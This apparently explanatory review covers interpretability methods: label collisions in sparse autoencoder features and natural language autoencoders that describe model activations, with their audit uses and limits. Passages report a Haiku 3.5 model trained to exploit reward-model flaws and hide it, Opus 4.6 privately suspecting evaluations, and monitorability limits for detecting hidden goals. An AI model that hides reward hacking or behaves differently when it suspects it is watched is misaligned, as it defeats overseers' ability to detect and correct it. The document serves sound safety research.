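Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence about what a model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but O'Neill and colleagues recount that a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

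## How much survives when activations and features are described in words?

A sparse autoencoder finds features but doesn't name them. A person or a language model usually looks at the texts that activate a feature and writes a short label for it. A newer method has a language model describe a whole activation in a paragraph. With either method, a description can be true of one state but fit many others equally well.

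### When many features share a label

Suppose a researcher has labeled N features and picks one at random. Identifying it takes log₂ N bits. If n features have the same label as the chosen one, someone who reads the label still faces n equally likely candidates, which leaves log₂ n bits of uncertainty. Each such label comes up with probability n/N, so the average information that a label L gives about the feature F is

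I(F;L) = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n,

where the sum runs over the distinct labels. With eight features, identifying one takes 3 bits. If one label covers four of them, another covers two, and the last two features have labels of their own, the remaining uncertainty is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25 bits. The labels therefore supply 1.75 bits.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, applied this formula to labels that experts had written for 722 features of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The experts had used only 235 different labels, so many features shared a label. McCann calls this descriptive collision, and it affected 82.1% of the features. A label supplied 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

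The label "plural nouns" alone covers 101 features and accounts for about a third of the missing information. McCann reports an average of 3.07 features per label, but a randomly chosen feature is in a group of more than 20 with the same label, on average, because so many features belong to the largest groups. If a study concludes that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" for some task, the label could refer to any of the 101.

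Different features probably end up with the same short label more because people reuse familiar phrases than because there are too few labels. McCann argues that these collisions are unavoidable because there are far fewer short labels than features, but three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow a trillion combinations. Most are nonsense, though a few million sensible ones would be enough for most feature dictionaries.

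### Testing whether a label fits only one feature

Researchers usually test a feature's label by giving it to a language model along with some new texts. The model predicts which texts activate the feature, and the label scores well if the predictions are right. Suppose one feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and another to plural nouns in recipes. If the test compares texts that activate a feature with random texts, the label "plural nouns" could score well for both features. Each test covers only one feature, so a label's score doesn't drop when it also fits another.

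McCann proves that two features with the same label must get the same score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. This is true almost by definition, and no description of when such features are active could distinguish them. The practical problem is features that are active on many, but not all, of the same texts.

To detect these cases, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For each feature f, it uses the k features that are most often active on the same texts. For each of these neighbors g, it takes pairs of texts, where t⁺ activates only f and t⁻ activates only g. The judge sees f's label and estimates how likely each text is to activate the feature. The score is

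S = (1/k) Σ P[J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)],

where J is the judge's estimate and the sum runs over the neighbors. In the example, "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 for the algebra feature against the recipe feature, which is no better than guessing. "Plural nouns in algebra" would score close to 1.

McCann estimates that this test, with eight neighbors and four pairs for each, would take about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary test. McCann hasn't run it, and the results would depend on how researchers choose the neighbors. Another proposal, which needs less compute, divides a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share the label. This would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. But a labeler could avoid that penalty by adding a meaningless serial number to each label. The discrimination score wouldn't reward this, because the number wouldn't help the judge.

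The 70% figure comes from a single set of features that is unlikely to be typical. Its most common labels nearly all concern grammatical number or gender, so it probably contains unusually many similar features. The figure was 62% for Gemma's features alone and 81% for Pythia's.

McCann also counts features from different models and layers together. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 combinations of layer and component, and an auditor usually knows which one a feature belongs to. For that label, knowing the combination could reduce the remaining uncertainty from 6.7 bits to as little as 2.5. It wouldn't remove every collision, because the ten features labeled "she" all come from the same layer and component.

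McCann also treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, which makes collisions look rarer. But the count leaves out notes that the experts attached to 70 features, such as "algebra contexts", which makes collisions look more common.

The number of features is also unclear. McCann lists 470 from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which gives 746 rather than 722. If the other 24 were simply missing, including them would put the share between about 68% and 71%, whatever their labels, so the discrepancy matters little. McCann also expects labels written by language models to collide more often but hasn't measured them, which is a bigger gap.

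### How a natural language autoencoder works

A paragraph can hold more detail than a three-word label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then test the description by rebuilding the activation from it. Each autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model under study.

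The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation h inserted in place of a token's embedding. It writes a few short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula turns its activation at the last token into ĥ, a reconstruction of h.

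Training has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many text snippets, focusing on what a model would need in order to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and receives the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ‖².

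Reinforcement learning makes higher-reward descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor keeps learning to rebuild activations from the descriptions. The activations are first scaled to length 1, so a description only has to convey their direction. The team also took the logarithm of the error and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier writing style.

After the first stage, the autoencoders typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. After the second, those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained 60–80%. They studied Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and released autoencoders for several open models. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released verbalizers write at most 150 tokens. At 17 bits per token, that is at most 2,550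 bits, compared with 57,344 for an activation in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. To check the final versions for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor used was in the text's ordinary meaning.

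### Audits and invented claims

The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned the other language long before the reply began, which made the team suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

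They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of transcripts flagged. But the method can miss suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search for openly stated suspicions.

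Another test used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder had less effect on how many of the model's odd behaviors the agents found. It also gave no benefit when the agents could search just the pretraining documents, where the answer was easy to find.

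This success doesn't prove that the activations contained the answer. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model it was describing, so its weights already held what that model had learned about reward models. Because the verbalizer can draw on this knowledge, the data processing inequality doesn't limit its descriptions to what the activation contained. An auditor may not care whether a useful clue comes from the activation or the verbalizer's weights.

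The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For example, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to test single claims reliably. The team advises reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

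One study found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) instead reports that unsupported details increased as descriptions of activations became more useful for predicting a model's behavior. The two studies used different models and measures, so either trend may depend on the setup.

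Chen's proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor predict the full distribution of activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess. Suppose one description implies that a number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and another implies that it is equally likely to be anywhere between about −1.73 and 1.73. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual reward can't distinguish the two descriptions, but Flow-NLA's can. Chen reports that Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness across Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

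### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description might allow an accurate reconstruction without explaining what the activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might list those words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the state, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be true, false or absent without affecting the reward.

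A description can also identify an activation by repeating the text that produced it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it explained 64% of the variance in Qwen3-8B's activations. A natural language autoencoder that received the activations at 12 positions explained about 80%, but its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their descriptions are too short to repeat the whole context, but the 12-token result suggests that a short quotation can be enough to recover much of an activation.

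Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The experiment used 40 conversations and took the verbalizer's own description of one activation from each as the true one. The reconstructor then rebuilt an activation from this description and from several alternatives. A description won a comparison if its reconstruction pointed closer to the real activation:

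| Alternative description | Comparisons won by the original |
|---|---|
| Description of an activation from another conversation | 100% |
| Original with one claim changed to a false one | 60.2% |
| Original with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. But when another language model changed a single claim in it, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original's win rate against the altered version was close to the 50% expected by chance (35 conversations, 95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%).

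The geometry explains why small changes are hard to detect. The reconstruction already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. Pythagoras' theorem, a good approximation for angles this small, gives a new error of √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees. This matches the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for a false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so rewording affected the reconstruction error more than making a claim false did.

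Unfamiliar wording doesn't seem to explain the failure. When another model reworded whole descriptions without changing their meaning, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation.

The experiment probably overstates the method's quality in one way and understates it in another. Alternatives from other conversations are easy to rule out, just as "plural nouns" is easy to distinguish from "French cooking". Activations from neighboring tokens would be a harder test, as McCann's similar features are for labels. On the other hand, the original descriptions may have contained false claims. Replacing one false claim with another gives the original no advantage, which would pull the result toward 50%.

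A human auditor might do better than the reconstructor, although Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor sets an upper limit because it can compare each description with the real activation. A small probe on the reconstructor's output distinguished original descriptions from reworded ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the comparison of directions. The output therefore contains information that the simple comparison misses, although Denamganaï hasn't tested the probe on false claims. A person could also check many claims against the conversation itself. The experiment didn't cover claims about what the model plans or intends, which matter most for oversight.

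Other work supports the general criticism. Denamganaï's review describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained one autoencoder on implausible descriptions in the first stage of training. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard autoencoder, even though a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how much reversing a claim worsens reconstruction, and describes a case where reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

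One reply is that changing a description can change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to suggest "mouse", converted both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give the odd number a user had asked for, instead of the even number that its instructions said would be rewarded.

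Šekrst and Geld accept that such results link a state to the model's behavior. But they argue that the evidence comes from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score, and that it doesn't show whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or something else. They recommend reporting claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, and testing some of the claims about its role by intervening. They also want auditors to publish the error rate for claims they can check, and to demand stronger evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences.

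Anthropic's team already treats descriptions as hypotheses, so it agrees with Šekrst and Geld on much of the practical advice. Their harder objection is that independent checks are scarcest for hidden goals and deception, which are the main reasons to use the method. Interventions can help there, but they test what a state does more directly than what it means.

### Better reconstruction, worse auditing

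More training could make descriptions less useful if reconstruction rewards the wrong details. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several auditing tests over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but two scores fell. One measured whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a math problem the model had solved without writing any steps. The other measured whether descriptions revealed when a prose passage's author had lived.

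Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information may be missing from a description. The first is that the activation doesn't contain it. One test was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Scores on this test and on guessing the age of a blog's author stopped improving early and didn't respond to changes in the method.

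The second is that the information is present but contributes little to reconstruction. A short description can hold only so much, so training may replace a clue about the author's era with a detail that helps rebuild the activation more accurately. They explain the two falling scores this way. The earlier two-entry example had the same problem.

The third is that the reward favors reporting the information but the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to do it. Recovery of secret words and of concepts that researchers had added to the activations kept improving for most of training. If so, more or better training should help, whereas in the second case the reward would have to change.

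They also tried 50 extra rounds at the end of training in which a language model compared each description with the text so far and several possible continuations. It rewarded specific, correct claims and penalized false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate and did no clear harm on the other tests, except that the descriptions mentioned added concepts less often.

Penalizing false claims throughout training worked less well because the descriptions became vague. One source text announced a Korean language program's event and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The standard verbalizer wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The version trained with the penalty throughout described an academic event, probably at a university, which is more accurate but fits far more texts.

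Vague claims are also a form of coarse-graining. Denamganaï suggests a measure under which a claim true of half of all activations carries 1 bit, while a claim true of only 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. A verbalizer can therefore make fewer mistakes by giving the reader less information. The brief version of the training mostly avoided this, as a judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

### What descriptions reveal beyond the prompt

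If descriptions only summarized the prompt, an auditor could read the prompt instead. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether descriptions reveal more, using models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. They used three secret words, four base models, and verbalizers that Anthropic had trained only on the original models.

The three fine-tuned versions of each base model received identical prompts that contained none of the secret words. At the prompt positions, 12–25% of the verbalizer's descriptions named the model's own secret word, while at most 2.8% named another model's word. Since the text and the verbalizer were the same for all three versions, the difference must have come from the activations.

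In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same neutral prompt, then used the verbalizer to describe only the difference. They tested 20 secret words for each of four base models and recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so an auditor wouldn't need a question designed to draw out the secret.

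The descriptions usually mentioned a model's own word much more often than other models' words. The main exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which came up for every model, so success on those two is weak evidence.

A verbalizer doesn't always work on a modified model. For lightly fine-tuned versions of the Qwen model and the two Gemma models, the share of variance explained usually changed little or rose, but for Llama-3.3-70B it fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts related to the secret. A Qwen model retrained heavily on code changed so much that the original autoencoder was no longer usable.

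Descriptions can also make information in a text easier to use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group, native language or historical period, using either the text or descriptions of its own activations on that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. Given only the text, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen, so the text already contained the information and the descriptions put it into a form that Qwen could use.

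A secret word is an unusually easy target because it is specific and the fine-tuning makes it prominent. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested three Qwen models whose fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports had made them misbehave more broadly. An AI agent that used the descriptions to infer what the fine-tuning had done received an average grade of 2.67 out of 5. It received 3.18 and 3.55 with two other methods of reading activation differences, and 1.80 when it questioned the models without access to their activations. The descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, so the agent's conclusions rarely included the bad behavior.
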